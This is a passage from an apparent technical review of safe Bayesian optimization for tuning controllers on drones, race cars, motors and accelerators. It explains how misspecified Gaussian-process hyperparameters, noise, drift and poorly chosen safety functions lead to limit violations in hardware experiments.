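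More trials are of limited help in fitting the length scale, because a safe search tests only settings that the current model predicts are safe. Data showing a steep drop beyond the certified set would shorten the fitted length scale, but the search has to get close to the drop to detect it. If the length scale is already too long, the first trial to reveal the drop may be a violation.

Berkenkamp and colleagues cite a theorem from Bull's *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) to support their decision not to refit the model during the search. Bull studied expected improvement, a common rule for choosing the next trial. With a fixed kernel, the search eventually finds the minimum of any function in the kernel's family, but if the program keeps re-estimating the kernel's parameters from the readings, there are some smooth functions for which it never finds the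 minimum. In Bull's setting the program also fits the mean and the prior variance, so if the first readings are all equal, the fitted prior variance is zero and the model predicts a constant function with no uncertainty.

The theorem is about noise-free searches that miss the best setting, not about safety, but the same mechanism applies to safe searches. An overconfident model makes an ordinary search ignore a region that it should explore, and it can make a safe search treat a dangerous region as safe.

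In ordinary optimization, the standard precaution is to spread the first few trials over the whole input range before fitting anything. A safe search cannot do this, since some of those trials would be unsafe. Another precaution is to restrict the hyperparameters to a range chosen in advance. In the example with two equal readings, the fitted length scale would then be the upper end of that range, so the user's limit, not the data, would determine safety.

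*Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters* (2014) gives a simulated example in which averaging over many possible hyperparameter values fails, even though it is more careful than picking one.

### The racing car

In their review, Stenger and colleagues attribute the racing-car violations in *A model-free algorithm to safely approach the handling limit of an autonomous racecar* (Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann, 2019) to misspecified hyperparameters. The tests used a full-size racing car whose planning software kept forward and sideways acceleration within set limits. The search adjusted a scale factor for these limits to find the shortest lap time that the existing controller could achieve.

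Wischnewski and colleagues describe the operation as reliable and safe in simulations of several vehicle setups, and report that the algorithm worked on the real car. The review doesn't include the number of violations, what the team did about them, or whether they happened on the track or in simulation. The case therefore can't help estimate how often hardware tests break their limits.

The study is still informative about the usual precautions, because the review lists it among those that used a confidence factor of 2, a Matérn kernel with short length scales, and fixed hyperparameters. If the team fixed the hyperparameters before the violations, the values turned out to be wrong, and fixing them did not prevent violations. If it settled on the values after seeing the violations, they came from unsafe trials, which a safe search is supposed to avoid.

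A car near its limit of grip would be a difficult case for any kernel that uses one length scale everywhere. While the tyres hold, a slightly higher acceleration limit probably changes the car's deviation from its path very little. Once they start to slide, the deviation can grow quickly. A length scale that suits the car's behaviour before the tyres slide is too long for its behaviour afterwards, and the early readings all come from before they slide.

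### Fixing the settings before the first trial

Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the drone's fixed hyperparameters to reflect what they already knew. They set the length scale to 0.05 because they expected a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain to alter performance considerably. For the linear controller, they set the prior standard deviation to 5% and the noise standard deviation to 10% of the starting controller's performance. For the nonlinear controller, they set the prior standard deviation to 20% of the starting performance because they expected to improve on it by about that much.

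Stenger and colleagues list eight works on safe optimization that fixed their hyperparameters, including the drone, the four-legged robot and the racing car. Fixing them removes the feedback between the model and its data and meets the theorem's condition that the kernel stay the same throughout the run, but the chosen kernel may still be wrong. A length scale twice as long as it should be would carry the 30% risk in the table whether a person or a program had set it. According to the review, it is not always clear how to choose the values when the function is truly unknown.

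With fixed kernel settings, a surprising reading also cannot increase the model's uncertainty, because the standard deviations do not depend on the measured values. A team can still compare each new reading with the predicted range before updating the model, and stop the search if readings fall outside that range more often than the model predicts. This may catch a bad length scale before a violation, though the first surprising reading could also come from the steep drop that causes the violation.

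### Asking an expert to look

At the Swiss accelerators, operators used their experience to check the model's predicted safe range. Kirschner and colleagues, who recommend plotting this range, did so live during the search, one line through the space of settings at a time, so that an expert could adjust the length scale if the range looked wrong.

They demonstrate this by modelling an artificial function with three different length scales. With a length scale of 0.1, the certified range grew in small steps, and with 0.2 it grew in larger ones. With 0.5, the model predicted the wrong safe range after the first measurement, and the search then chose an unsafe setting. The error was visible on the plot before that trial, but only to someone who knew roughly where the true limit was.

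An experienced operator may have this knowledge, which cannot be learned from the first few readings. Someone who has adjusted a particular magnet for years can probably judge a safe range for it, but judging one for a line along which all 16 magnets change at once is much harder. No theorem covers the operator's judgement. If the operator changes the length scale after seeing the readings, the kernel again depends on the data, as it does in maximum-likelihood fitting. Shortening the length scale in response to a suspicious plot is a sensible precaution, but lengthening it because the search has been slow and nothing has gone wrong yet is much riskier.

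### Learning the settings from related machines

A manufacturer that has already tuned many similar machines can use their data to choose a prior. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022) presents a method that uses such data to measure how reliable a candidate prior's uncertainty is, and looks for priors that are cautious enough to be safe without slowing the search unnecessarily. In tests on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made the search faster while maintaining safety.

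Choosing kernel settings from earlier machines' data avoids the worst problem of fitting during the search, because the data exist before the new machine's first trial and can cover a much wider range of settings. But it assumes, without proof, that the new machine resembles the old ones. Suppose an engineer knew the correct length scale for each of nine motors and used the shortest for a tenth. Even if all ten came from the same production line, the tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of needing an even shorter length scale. A worn bearing or a different load could also make it an outlier in ways the earlier data don't show.

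### Widening the intervals to cover unknown settings

Capone and colleagues accept that the length scales are unknown and make the intervals wide enough for all plausible values. The user begins with a hyperprior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the length scales before the first trial. Bayes' rule updates it with the readings. The method then picks a shortest value $\ell_i'$ and a longest value $\ell_i''$ for each of the machine's settings, such that the true length scales lie between them with a chosen probability. It calculates the posterior standard deviation with the shortest values and multiplies it by

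$$\bar\beta = \gamma\left(\beta_{\max}+\frac{2\lVert y\rVert}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\prod_i \frac{\ell_i''}{\ell_i'}}$$

Here $\beta_{\max}$ is the largest confidence factor needed for any length scale in the range, and $\lVert y\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared readings. The $\lVert y\rVert$ term is needed because the posterior mean also depends on the length scale.

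In the example with two equal readings, this approach would keep the true length scale among the plausible ones unless the hyperprior had excluded it. In experiments by Capone and colleagues, the bound performed significantly better than the bounds from an ordinary GP and from a GP that averages over hyperparameters.

However, the intervals can become very wide. If there are six gains and the longest length scale for each is twice the shortest, $\gamma$ is 8. For a single reading of 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the term with $\lVert y\rVert$ is 40, so the total factor is 336 if $\beta_{\max}$ is 2. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller term if the posterior means differ little, and note that $\gamma$ can often be smaller for the squared exponential kernel. Even without the term, a $\gamma$ of 8 would give a factor of 16. The noise-free reading from the start of this section would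 then certify only settings within 0.12 times the shortest length scale, instead of 0.83 times.

The bound also assumes that the safety function is a random draw from a GP with a kernel of the chosen type, that the same length scales apply over the whole range, and that the hyperprior is right. Capone and colleagues consider the assumption of a random draw mild, but it makes the guarantee an average over possible functions, as does the defence of a constant confidence factor. They add that their approach does not carry over easily to the setting of the SafeOpt theorem.

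They also reject a simpler 2019 idea of starting with a long length scale and gradually shortening it. This lets an ordinary search eventually find the optimum, but a safe search would run its first trials with the least cautious model.

### Settings so cautious that the search stops

Choosing a very short length scale and a large prior variance makes violations less likely, but it can leave the search with nothing new to try. On a grid like the drone's, with 100 values per gain, neighbouring values are about 0.007 apart. With the squared exponential kernel and the reading from the first example, a length scale below about 0.0085 would put even the nearest neighbour outside the certified set, and the search would keep repeating the starting setting. The drone's actual length scale was about six times that threshold.

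Noise and prior variance can cause the same problem. In the drone's second task, the safety function was the gap between the largest angular velocity and the limit of 0.5 radians per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that this gap was typically less than 0.1 because the manoeuvre was hard to perform more gently. They set the prior standard deviation to 0.25 and the noise standard deviation to 0.1. With a confidence factor of 2, a single reading of 0.1 would give a lower bound of about −0.1 at the setting where the drone had just flown safely. Certifying that setting from the data alone would take five such readings. The algorithm could still start because it always treats the initial setting as safe.

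Berkenkamp and colleagues found that their settings for this task were conservative and required more flights, though the drone still improved. *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* predicts this kind of delay when error bounds are too wide.

A stalled search wastes machine time, but the team can see that it has stalled. An overconfident search expands quickly and finds better settings, so it may look successful until the first violation. The team may therefore be tempted to increase the length scale until the search makes good progress. If it does so without knowledge of the machine, it is basing a safety assumption on the speed of the search.

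## How do noise, drift and unmodelled dynamics lead to violations?

A search with a suitable kernel and a large enough confidence factor can still break a limit. The SafeOpt theorem applies to the average result of a setting on a machine that does not change during the run. Individual trials scatter around that average, and real machines warm up, wear out and lose battery charge. Methods that control the machine's state from moment to moment can also break limits because their model of the motion leaves out some forces and delays.

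### A safe average and an unsafe trial

The drone's varying starting position was noise that changed the machine's actual behaviour. Stenger and colleagues define the cost of a setting as an expected value over such variation. If a safety function is also defined as an expected value, a setting whose average lies exactly on the threshold breaks the limit in half of its trials when the scatter is Gaussian, but all of those trials count as safe under the theorem.

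Collecting more data makes violations from noise more likely. As the model becomes more accurate, the search moves closer to the limit, but the scatter between trials stays the same. For a trial at the edge of the certified set with a confidence factor of 2, the chance of crossing the limit rises from 8% to 42% when the model's standard deviation $\sigma_n$ falls from the noise standard deviation to a tenth of it.

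Keeping individual trials safe requires a second margin. If $\rho(a)$ is the standard deviation of the real variation at setting $a$, a rule that holds the risk of each trial to about 1% is

$$\mu_n(a) - \beta\,\sigma_n(a) - 2.33\,\rho(a) \ge h$$

More data shrinks the middle term but not the last one. If $\rho$ is known and constant, the user can raise the threshold by $2.33\rho$ and run ordinary SafeOpt.

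The variation is often not constant. For instance, high gains can amplify small disturbances that low gains suppress. Suppose the average is 0.3 above the threshold at both the cautious starting gains and more aggressive ones, but the standard deviation is 0.1 at the cautious gains and 0.3 at the aggressive ones. A trial then falls below the threshold 0.13% of the time at the cautious gains and 16% of the time at the aggressive ones.

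Noise that grows with the setting also undermines the guarantee for the average. A GP with one noise variance, measured at the starting gains, underestimates the noise standard deviation at the aggressive gains by a factor of three. After a single reading there, two posterior standard deviations equal only two thirds of the error's true standard deviation. The lower bound then lies above the true average about 25% of the time, compared with 2.3% for an accurate model. The usual precaution of repeating the starting setting does not help, because the noise is smallest there. The theorem applies only if the noise scale $R$ covers the noisiest setting the search may visit.

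Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, violates the sub-Gaussian premise. A standard example is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which, when scaled to the same standard deviation as a Gaussian, gives a 0.31% chance of an error beyond four standard deviations in the dangerous direction. That is about a hundred times the Gaussian figure. Over 100 trials, the chance of at least one such error is 27% instead of 0.3%. No value of $R$ satisfies the premise for this distribution, so a larger confidence factor cannot restore the guarantee. An outlier in the other direction can also lead the search to certify unsafe neighbours.

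Heavy tails could have contributed to the violations on the electric motor, but Wang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of noise there.

### Risk-averse tuning of a semiconductor machine

Risk-averse tuning looks for settings that perform well and also behave consistently. König, Ozols and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning*, tried it on a linear positioning axis of a type used in semiconductor production. Their method, RAGoOSE, minimizes

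$$f(a) + \alpha\,\rho^2(a)$$

where $f$ is the average tracking error, $\rho^2$ is its variance between repetitions, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search avoids variable settings. To estimate the variance, the machine repeats each setting ten times. Three GPs model the average error, its variance and the safety function. The method builds on GoOSE, a relative of SafeOpt that enlarges the certified set only where this could help it reach a promising setting.

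The team tuned three gains and one feedforward parameter, which adds a command proportional to the desired acceleration. The safety function measured vibration in the velocity error, and they set its limit from a few earlier experiments. They did one run ignoring risk ($\alpha = 0$) and another avoiding it ($\alpha = 100$), each with 100 iterations and a confidence factor of 3.

| Controller | Tracking error (nm) | Variance between repetitions (nm²) |
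|---|---|---|
| RAGoOSE, $\alpha = 0$ | 2.459 | 0.00919 |
| RAGoOSE, $\alpha = 100$ | 2.543 | 0.00835 |
| Machine's built-in auto-tuner | 4.987 | 0.00583 |

Avoiding risk lowered the variance by 9% and raised the tracking error by 3%. König and colleagues explain that the most accurate settings on this machine were also among the least noisy, so giving up accuracy could reduce the noise only slightly. The auto-tuner had the lowest variance but twice the tracking error.

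Neither run violated the vibration limit, so the experiment cannot show that risk aversion made the search safer. It was also unlikely to, because RAGoOSE models changing noise only in the tracking error. It assumes constant noise in the safety function, so its certified set has no extra margin at settings where the vibration varies more. The team names modelling changing noise in the safety function as a possible extension.

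In a synthetic test with 30 runs of 200 iterations, the observed safety value crossed the limit in 0.03% of cases with RAGoOSE and 0.07% with GoOSE. If these are percentages of all 6,000 iterations, RAGoOSE had about two violations and GoOSE about four, too few to show a difference between the methods. With a constrained optimizer that only gives less weight to risky settings, the value crossed the limit in 7.9% of cases.

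Repeating trials to estimate variance also increases the chance of a violation. If a setting has a 1% chance of crossing the limit in each trial, ten trials have a 9.6% chance of at least one crossing. On the positioning axis, an iteration took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 seconds for the team's earlier method.

### When the machine changes after certification

The standard GP formulas don't account for when a reading was made, so the uncertainty at a tried setting never grows as the reading ages. If the machine changes, the search keeps classifying settings as safe based on readings that no longer describe the machine.

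Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, caused such a change on purpose. They tuned four gains of the position controller on a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, while it flew figures of eight. Partway through each run, they reduced the gains of the inner controller, which keeps the drone at the right tilt, by a constant factor. This has the same effect as giving that controller a wrong value for the drone's moment of inertia.

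They compared three versions of SafeOpt. Continuous SafeOpt kept searching after the change. Limited SafeOpt searched for a fixed number of flights, nine on the real drone, and was already using the best gains it had found when the change came. Event-triggered SafeOpt restarted the search when it detected a change. All three used a confidence factor of 2, chosen because the battery allowed only a few flights.

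| Method | Crashes in simulation, inner gains × 0.65 | Crashes on the drone, inner gains × 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous SafeOpt | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 |
| Limited SafeOpt | 0 | 2 of 10 |
| Event-triggered SafeOpt | 0 | 0 of 10 |

In simulation, continuing to search with old data clearly caused the crashes, since both methods that avoided this stayed safe. The hardware results suggest the same cause but are much weaker evidence. If all three methods had the same crash risk on the real drone, all four crashes would have occurred with the two ordinary versions about 18% of the time.

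The crashes with limited SafeOpt need another explanation, because that version had stopped trying new gains. Holzapfel and colleagues take them as a sign that the previous gains still influenced the next flight to some extent, despite a pause between flights, but they did not test this explanation. The change on the real drone was also more severe than in the simulation, so gains that were safe before the change may have become unsafe.

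The event trigger compares each new measurement $y$ with the GP's prediction and reports a change when

$$|y - \mu(a)| > \tfrac34\sqrt{\rho_t}\,\sigma(a) + \tfrac14\,\bar w_t$$

Here $\sqrt{\rho_t}$ is a factor and $\bar w_t$ is an allowance for noise. Both grow slowly with the number of flights since the last restart. After an alarm, the drone flies with the manufacturer's gains, and the algorithm keeps only the readings from that flight and the one that raised the alarm. The theory behind the trigger uses both terms at full size, which limits false alarms. The team reduced them because the full threshold becomes so wide over time that the trigger can miss real changes.

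The safety proof depends on three assumptions about changes. The backup gains must be safe in every condition, the trigger must detect every change that matters, and the gains in use when the change occurs must not cause a crash immediately. The trigger is least sensitive during exploration because SafeOpt deliberately chooses settings with wide intervals, which raise the threshold. No trigger can prevent a crash in the first flight after a change, because detecting the change requires a measurement from that flight. In the filmed example, continuous SafeOpt crashed two flights after the change, which left time for an alarm.

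### Building change into the model

If the drift is gradual and the user can bound its speed, the search can shrink the certified set before any reading shows a change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) does this with an algorithm called TVSafeOpt. Its kernel treats time as an extra input, and the user supplies a limit $L_t$ on how much a safety function can change in one time step. The algorithm widens each earlier interval by $L_t$ at every step and subtracts $L_t$ once more when it certifies a setting.

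Suppose a setting's lower bound is 0.3 above the limit and the safety function can change by at most 0.02 per trial. Without fresh readings, the setting stays certified for at least 14 more trials. After that, it may lose certification. If no certified settings remain, the algorithm stops.

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every certified setting is safe at every time step. The proof assumes a correct $L_t$, a bounded RKHS norm, sub-Gaussian noise and a limit on the slope between settings. They argue that event triggers may be unreliable during a change, but their own method has trouble with sudden changes. To cover a fault that could lower the safety function by 0.5 in one step, $L_t$ would have to be 0.5, and the search could certify only settings with at least that much margin. They evaluated TVSafeOpt on synthetic data and in a case study of gas compressors.

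A third option is to measure the changing condition and give it to the GP as an input. König, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* on a rotational drive, a motor that turns an axis into position. They tuned three gains under limits on vibration and the largest tracking error. Their kernel multiplies the similarity between gains by the similarity between conditions, so a measurement taken under a different load counts for less.

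On the real drive, they first switched a feedforward gain four times, at intervals of 50 iterations, and gave the algorithm its value. In a second experiment, they wrapped elastic bands around the axis after 100 iterations to increase its resistance, and later removed them. The algorithm estimated the resistance from the average motor torque. Neither limit was exceeded in either experiment.

The team then repeated the feedforward experiment without giving the algorithm the changing value. After the first switch, some settings broke a limit, mostly the one on tracking error. The algorithm had accepted similar settings as safe under the earlier condition. König and colleagues do not report the number of violations, but the comparison is still a direct test of the cause, because the same machine went through the same changes with and without the extra input.

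Their simulations show that temporarily easier conditions can lead to later violations. They doubled the load's moment of inertia, which damped vibration, and the algorithm certified more aggressive gains as safe. When they restored the original inertia, those gains were unsafe, and the search broke both limits several times. The model also had readings for the same gains that differed by more than its noise level could explain, and its confidence intervals became unreliable. With the extra input, the search had no violations.

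This approach works only for conditions that the experimenter has thought to measure, and it needs at least one safe starting setting for every condition. When the team simulated a gradual change in damping, they used time as the condition, with a kernel that reduces the correlation between readings $m$ iterations apart to $0.9999^{m/2}$. If a setting is known perfectly at one iteration, after 100 more iterations its uncertainty is back to 10% of its value before any measurement, and after 300 it is back to 17%. If wear changed the system much faster than this, the confidence intervals would be too narrow.

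Trials of unpredictable length add to the difficulty. *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* (2026) describes a search in which how long a measurement takes depends on the conditions, so the time of the next safe query is not known in advance.

### Wind and a drone's safety controller

Methods that guarantee safe states depend on a model of how the machine moves. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tested one on drones that learned to fly up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. They described the vertical acceleration as

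$$\ddot z = k_T u + g + k_0 + d(x)$$

where $z$ is the height, $u$ the thrust command, $g$ gravity, and $k_T$ and $k_0$ constants measured on the ground. The unknown term $d(x)$ stands for everything else and depends on height and vertical speed. Reachability analysis computes the states from which the drone can avoid the floor and ceiling even if $d$ always takes its worst value within an assumed range. A learning controller may fly freely inside this safe region, and at its boundary a safety controller takes over.

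The assumed range of disturbances determines how late the safety controller can step in. Suppose a drone descends at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared in still air. If disturbances are assumed to reduce that braking by up to 2 metres per second squared, the drone needs 17 centimetres to stop, so the controller is designed to step in at that height. If the real disturbance reduces braking by 4, the drone needs 50 centimetres and hits the floor even though the controller works as designed.

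In the wind test, the team assumed a disturbance of at most 2 metres per second squared in either direction. After about 45 seconds, they switched on a fan on the floor that blew at the drone from the side and slightly upward. The controllers for tilt and sideways position had to work harder against the airflow, which also affected the vertical motion. The drone struck the ground repeatedly.

The team repeated the flight with an online check. A GP updated its estimate of $d$ from the measured motion, and the safety controller took over whenever

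$$P\big(d(x) \in \hat D(x) \mid \text{all measurements so far}\big)$$

fell below a chosen level, where $\hat D(x)$ is the assumed range at the current state. With this check, the drone detected the mismatch near the floor and avoided that region for the rest of the flight. The comparison is an experimental test of the check, and the fan was a known cause, although Fisac and colleagues show only one flight of each kind. The collisions are no evidence against a GP's intervals, because people had chosen the range of 2 metres per second squared. The GP's role was to notice that the range was wrong.

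In another flight, the GP itself produced an unsafe prediction. The drone began with a fixed range of 1.5 metres per second squared, which the program replaced after ten seconds with the GP's 95% intervals. The resulting safe region was too large, which the team attributes to the small number of data points. The program also refitted the kernel settings by maximum likelihood for each batch, which is risky with so few data. The online check repeatedly kept the drone from descending until a model based on 20 seconds of data replaced the first one, and no collision occurred.

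The drone checked only its current state, whereas the strongest guarantee in the theory requires the range to be right along an entire boundary around the safe region. The available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at a time. If 25 points were independent, their 95% intervals would all be right only 28% of the time, though correlation between neighbouring states makes the real figure higher. The theory also treats $d$ as a fixed function of the state, and switching on the fan violated that assumption.

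### Barrier functions and thrust limits

A barrier function $b(x)$ is positive inside the safe region and zero at its boundary. The controller chooses commands that satisfy

$$\dot b(x) \ge -\gamma\,b(x)$$

so the machine may approach the boundary only at a speed that falls to zero as it gets there. When part of the motion is unknown, a GP can supply a range for it, and the condition has to hold for the worst value in that range. *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates* (2017) applies barrier functions to drones.

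The inequality can become impossible to satisfy if the motors are already at full thrust. Software may then relax it with a slack variable, which allows a shortfall but penalises it. The controller keeps running, but the proof no longer applies at that moment. A delay between measurement and command has a similar effect, because the command satisfies the inequality for a state the machine has already left. Contact with the ground or a wall changes the forces abruptly, and a GP with a smooth kernel predicts such jumps poorly. These explanations follow from how the method works, not from experiments that traced a particular crash to them.

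### Race cars that replan fifty times a second

In model predictive control, a computer plans a short stretch of motion, applies the first command and plans again from the new state. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (2017) reports tests of this method on miniature race cars. With a poorly tuned standard tyre model, the car had several small collisions with the track boundary in 20 laps. The team then trained a GP on 325 data points to correct the model. Over another 20 laps, almost all the persistent problems disappeared, and the average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds. The team does not report how many collisions occurred with either controller.

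The new controller also kept a margin from the boundary. If $r$ is half the track's width and $s$ the standard deviation of the predicted position in its most uncertain direction, the planned path had to stay within

$$\tilde r = r - s\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

of the centreline. The constant $\chi^2$ sets the probability level, and the team chose 1. For a Gaussian prediction equally uncertain in all directions, the car then has a 39% chance of ending up within the allowed distance of its planned position. Not every larger error takes it off the track. On a straight section with the plan at the edge of the allowed region, the chance of crossing the boundary is 16% at each planned step. A 95% region would require a $\chi^2$ of 5.99 and a margin 2.4 times as wide.

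The team acknowledges that this controller cannot guarantee safety because it relies on several approximations. The software treats every predicted position as Gaussian and calculates the spread with a linear approximation of the motion. It applies the margin to only the first 20 of 30 planned steps and takes the variances from the previous plan. To save time, it also summarizes the GP with ten points.

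The second controller had a better model and a safety margin, and it also met its deadlines more often, so the experiment cannot establish which change prevented the collisions. It finished planning within the available 20 milliseconds in 99.8% of cases, compared with 76.3% for the first. The team attributes the first controller's slower planning to frequent large changes of plan. At 2 metres per second, a car travels 4 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, so late commands may have contributed to the collisions. The first controller's poor tyre model is also a plausible cause.

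A simulation in *L4acados* (2024), which describes software for this kind of control, isolates the model error better. The simulated race car has four-wheel drive, but the faulty model assumed rear-wheel drive and too much grip. The car left the track with that model, but stayed on with the exact model or with a GP correction and the associated margin. When the GP had no data, the car stayed close to the centreline and completed 15.7 laps in the allotted time, compared with 19.4 when the GP had 400 data points.

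Even with the exact model, the simulated car sometimes crossed the controller's own limit, a soft constraint inside the track edge that the optimizer could exceed for a penalty. The team attributes the crossings to delays in the simulator and to stopping each optimization after a single step, but did not test the two causes separately. The gap between the limit and the track edge was wide enough to keep the car on the track.

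The software also does not account for how a different command would change the uncertainty. A driver unsure of the grip might slow down to make the car more predictable, but this optimizer slows down only because a wider margin leaves less room on the track.

The team repeated the race with a real miniature car and three versions of the GP controller, but did not report how often the car crossed the boundaries. It also tested a full-size research vehicle in a double lane change at 30 kilometres per hour, requiring a 95% probability of staying inside the path. The predicted 95% intervals lay mostly within the boundaries, and the vehicle followed its path more accurately than with the uncorrected model. The GP was trained on an earlier drive through the same manoeuvre, so the test did not show how the controller would perform in a new manoeuvre or on a wet road.

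## What happens when the constraint omits a danger or is measured only after the trial?

In the 2016 drone crash, the safety limit required only that performance stay above 75% of the starting controller's, which had little to do with crashing. Berkenkamp and colleagues had switched from the linear position controller to a nonlinear one and were tuning its time constant, which sets how quickly the drone should reach its target, and its damping ratio, which sets how strongly the controller suppresses overshoot. The task was still to move one metre sideways. They scored each flight by its root-mean-square tracking error, the square root of the average squared distance from the target over five seconds.

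The starting time constant was 0.9. Shorter ones brought the drone to its target sooner and improved the score, and the region that the algorithm classified as safe eventually included values as low as 0.3. A standard position controller of this type commands the acceleration

$$u = \frac{e}{\tau^2} + \frac{2\zeta\,\dot e}{\tau}$$

where $e$ is the position error (the desired position minus the actual one), $\dot e$ the velocity error, $\tau$ the time constant and $\zeta$ the damping ratio. Cutting $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the reaction to a position error nine times as strong and the reaction to a velocity error three times as strong. The controller cannot tell a real error from a measurement error, so it amplifies sensor noise by the same factors. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that this amplified noise can lead to crashes. They aborted the run after the first serious one.

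### How a crash can pass the safety test

The theorem covers only the function that the user supplies, so a flight can have an acceptable tracking error and still end in a crash. Suppose the starting controller reduces an initial one-metre error exponentially with a time constant of one second. Its root-mean-square error over five seconds is 0.32 metres. A more aggressive controller with a time constant of 0.4 seconds would have an error of 0.20 metres. If the drone crashes near the end and spends the last quarter of a second a metre from its target, that error rises to 0.30 metres. This is still lower than the starting controller's error, so the guarantee on tracking error would hold despite the crash.

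If the crash comes early in the flight, the tracking error is large and the stated limit fails too. In that case, performance improves steadily as the time constant gets shorter, then drops abruptly at the first setting that crashes, which violates the theorem's assumption about the shape of the safety function. The published account does not give the tracking error of the crashed flight, so either explanation could apply. In both, the problem arises because the stated safety margin was growing while the drone was approaching instability. Each successful flight raised the predicted performance of more aggressive settings and made the algorithm more likely to certify them.

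The linear controller had avoided this problem because its score, unlike the new one, included a penalty for control effort. High gains need a lot of effort, so with this penalty the performance limit also discouraged violent manoeuvres.

To describe the danger more directly, Berkenkamp and colleagues added a second safety function,

$$g_2(a) = 0.5 - \max_k |\omega_k|$$

where $\omega_k$ is the drone's angular velocity at sample $k$, in radians per second. A drone that oscillates around its target rotates quickly back and forth, so a high angular velocity is a sign of trouble. With this limit, the search no longer expanded towards ever shorter time constants. It tried larger damping ratios, which allowed slightly shorter time constants without breaking the limit, and stopped expanding before any violation.

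The new limit of half a radian per second is still a proxy for safety. That rate, about 29 degrees per second, does no harm in itself, and a drone could drift slowly into a wall without reaching the limit. The team therefore added a maximum tracking error of 0.2 metres for the later circular flights. As they increased the speed, the motors reached maximum thrust and the drone fell behind its target. The tracking limit prevented speeds above 1.8 metres per second.

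Each added limit is another safety function that needs its own model with valid intervals, and the confidence factor that the theorem requires grows with the number of functions. This gives teams a reason to combine many dangers into one number, as at the Swiss proton accelerator, where combining them may have made the constraint harder to model.

### Scores that trade one danger for another

Theoretical work still commonly uses performance as the safety measure. In their 2025 paper for control engineers, Fiedler and colleagues consider a single constraint, that performance must not fall below a minimum. One of their example performance measures is the cost of a linear controller over an infinite time horizon. Using this cost to measure safety makes sense, because it normally grows without bound when the controller is unstable.

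A hardware trial lasts only a few seconds. Suppose a controller produces an oscillation that starts at one centimetre and doubles every two seconds. After five seconds it is less than six centimetres, which hardly affects the score, but after 20 seconds it would be more than ten metres. The controller could therefore pass every trial and still crash when run for longer.

On the electric motor, a controller could score well despite a large error in its final speed. Wang and colleagues subtracted 1.5 points for each radian per second of overshoot and 4 points for each radian per second of final error. The starting controller overshot by 11.8 radians per second, so eliminating the overshoot would add 17.7 points. Letting the final error grow from 0.067 to its limit of 2.5 radians per second would subtract only 9.7. With the settling time unchanged, a controller could therefore reach the limit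 on final error and still score eight points higher than the starting controller.

This matters for the three LineBO methods, whose software monitored only the score. The published results allow a partial check of the limit they never received:

| Method | Final speed error of its best controller (rad/s) | Share of the 2.5 limit |
|---|---|---|
| SafeCoordLineBO | 0.081 | 3% |
| SafeRandomLineBO | 0.409 | 16% |
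| SafeDescentLineBO | 1.681 | 67% |

All three controllers stayed within the limit. But SafeDescentLineBO's controller had gone two thirds of the way towards it, with a final error 25 times that of the starting controller, because it had nearly eliminated the overshoot. The table covers three of about 1,500 LineBO trials. The published results do not include the energy these controllers used, so the hard limit on control energy cannot be checked even for these three.

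Checking an omitted constraint after the trials can show which ones violated it, but it cannot protect the machine during those trials. It also cannot show how the method would have searched if the constraint had been included.

### Limits known only at the end

SafeOpt receives one value per safety function after each trial. In the drone experiments, the cameras and onboard sensors supplied 350 samples in five seconds. If the drone exceeded its angular velocity limit after 0.4 seconds, another 322 samples would arrive before SafeOpt received the maximum angular velocity and could choose different gains for the next flight.

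This delay is often a choice. Many quantities that summarize a whole trial reveal a breach much earlier:

| Safety function | When a breach becomes certain |
|---|---|
| Largest angular velocity of the drone | As soon as the drone exceeds the limit |
| Total control energy of the motor | As soon as the running total exceeds the limit |
| Root-mean-square error over a fixed time | As soon as the sum of squared errors exceeds what the limit allows |
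| Motor's speed error after settling | Only once the motor has settled |

Even an immediate alarm can come too late, because the breach has already happened. A limit on a total can also miss a brief danger. The motor's hard limit capped the sum of the squared control signal at 100,000 per trial. If a trial had 1,000 samples, a constant signal of 10 would reach that limit. A single spike of 200 in an otherwise quiet signal would reach only 40% of it, yet might be far more dangerous to the electronics. Wang and colleagues advise keeping current and voltage as hard limits in motor experiments, and these can be enforced at every instant.

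*Early Stopping Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (2025) presents a method that stops trials early, but it does so to save time when a trial looks unpromising. In its hardware test, the method reduced experiment time by up to 35%, although some settings led to crashes. Stopping trials for poor performance would not have helped the drone, because its dangerous controllers looked the most promising.

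A safety monitor has to respond to the danger itself, and what it can do depends on the machine. At the proton accelerator, the interlock switches off the beam, which leaves the machine in a harmless state. An operator can often stop a motor that responds badly, and Wang and colleagues consider human or software supervision adequate for poor tracking. But a person needs about a quarter of a second to react, which is a long time for a machine that is losing its balance. Switching off the power would make a flying drone or an upright pendulum fall, so such machines need a backup controller that takes over while recovery is still possible.

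### GoSafe and the pendulum

GoSafe uses backup controllers so that it can explore more boldly. SafeOpt can reach only settings connected to its starting point through a continuous safe region, and a better controller may lie beyond an unsafe gap. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, proposed to search on the far side of such gaps and to intervene if a trial went wrong. The method has three stages:

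1. It runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can neither enlarge the certified set nor find a better candidate.
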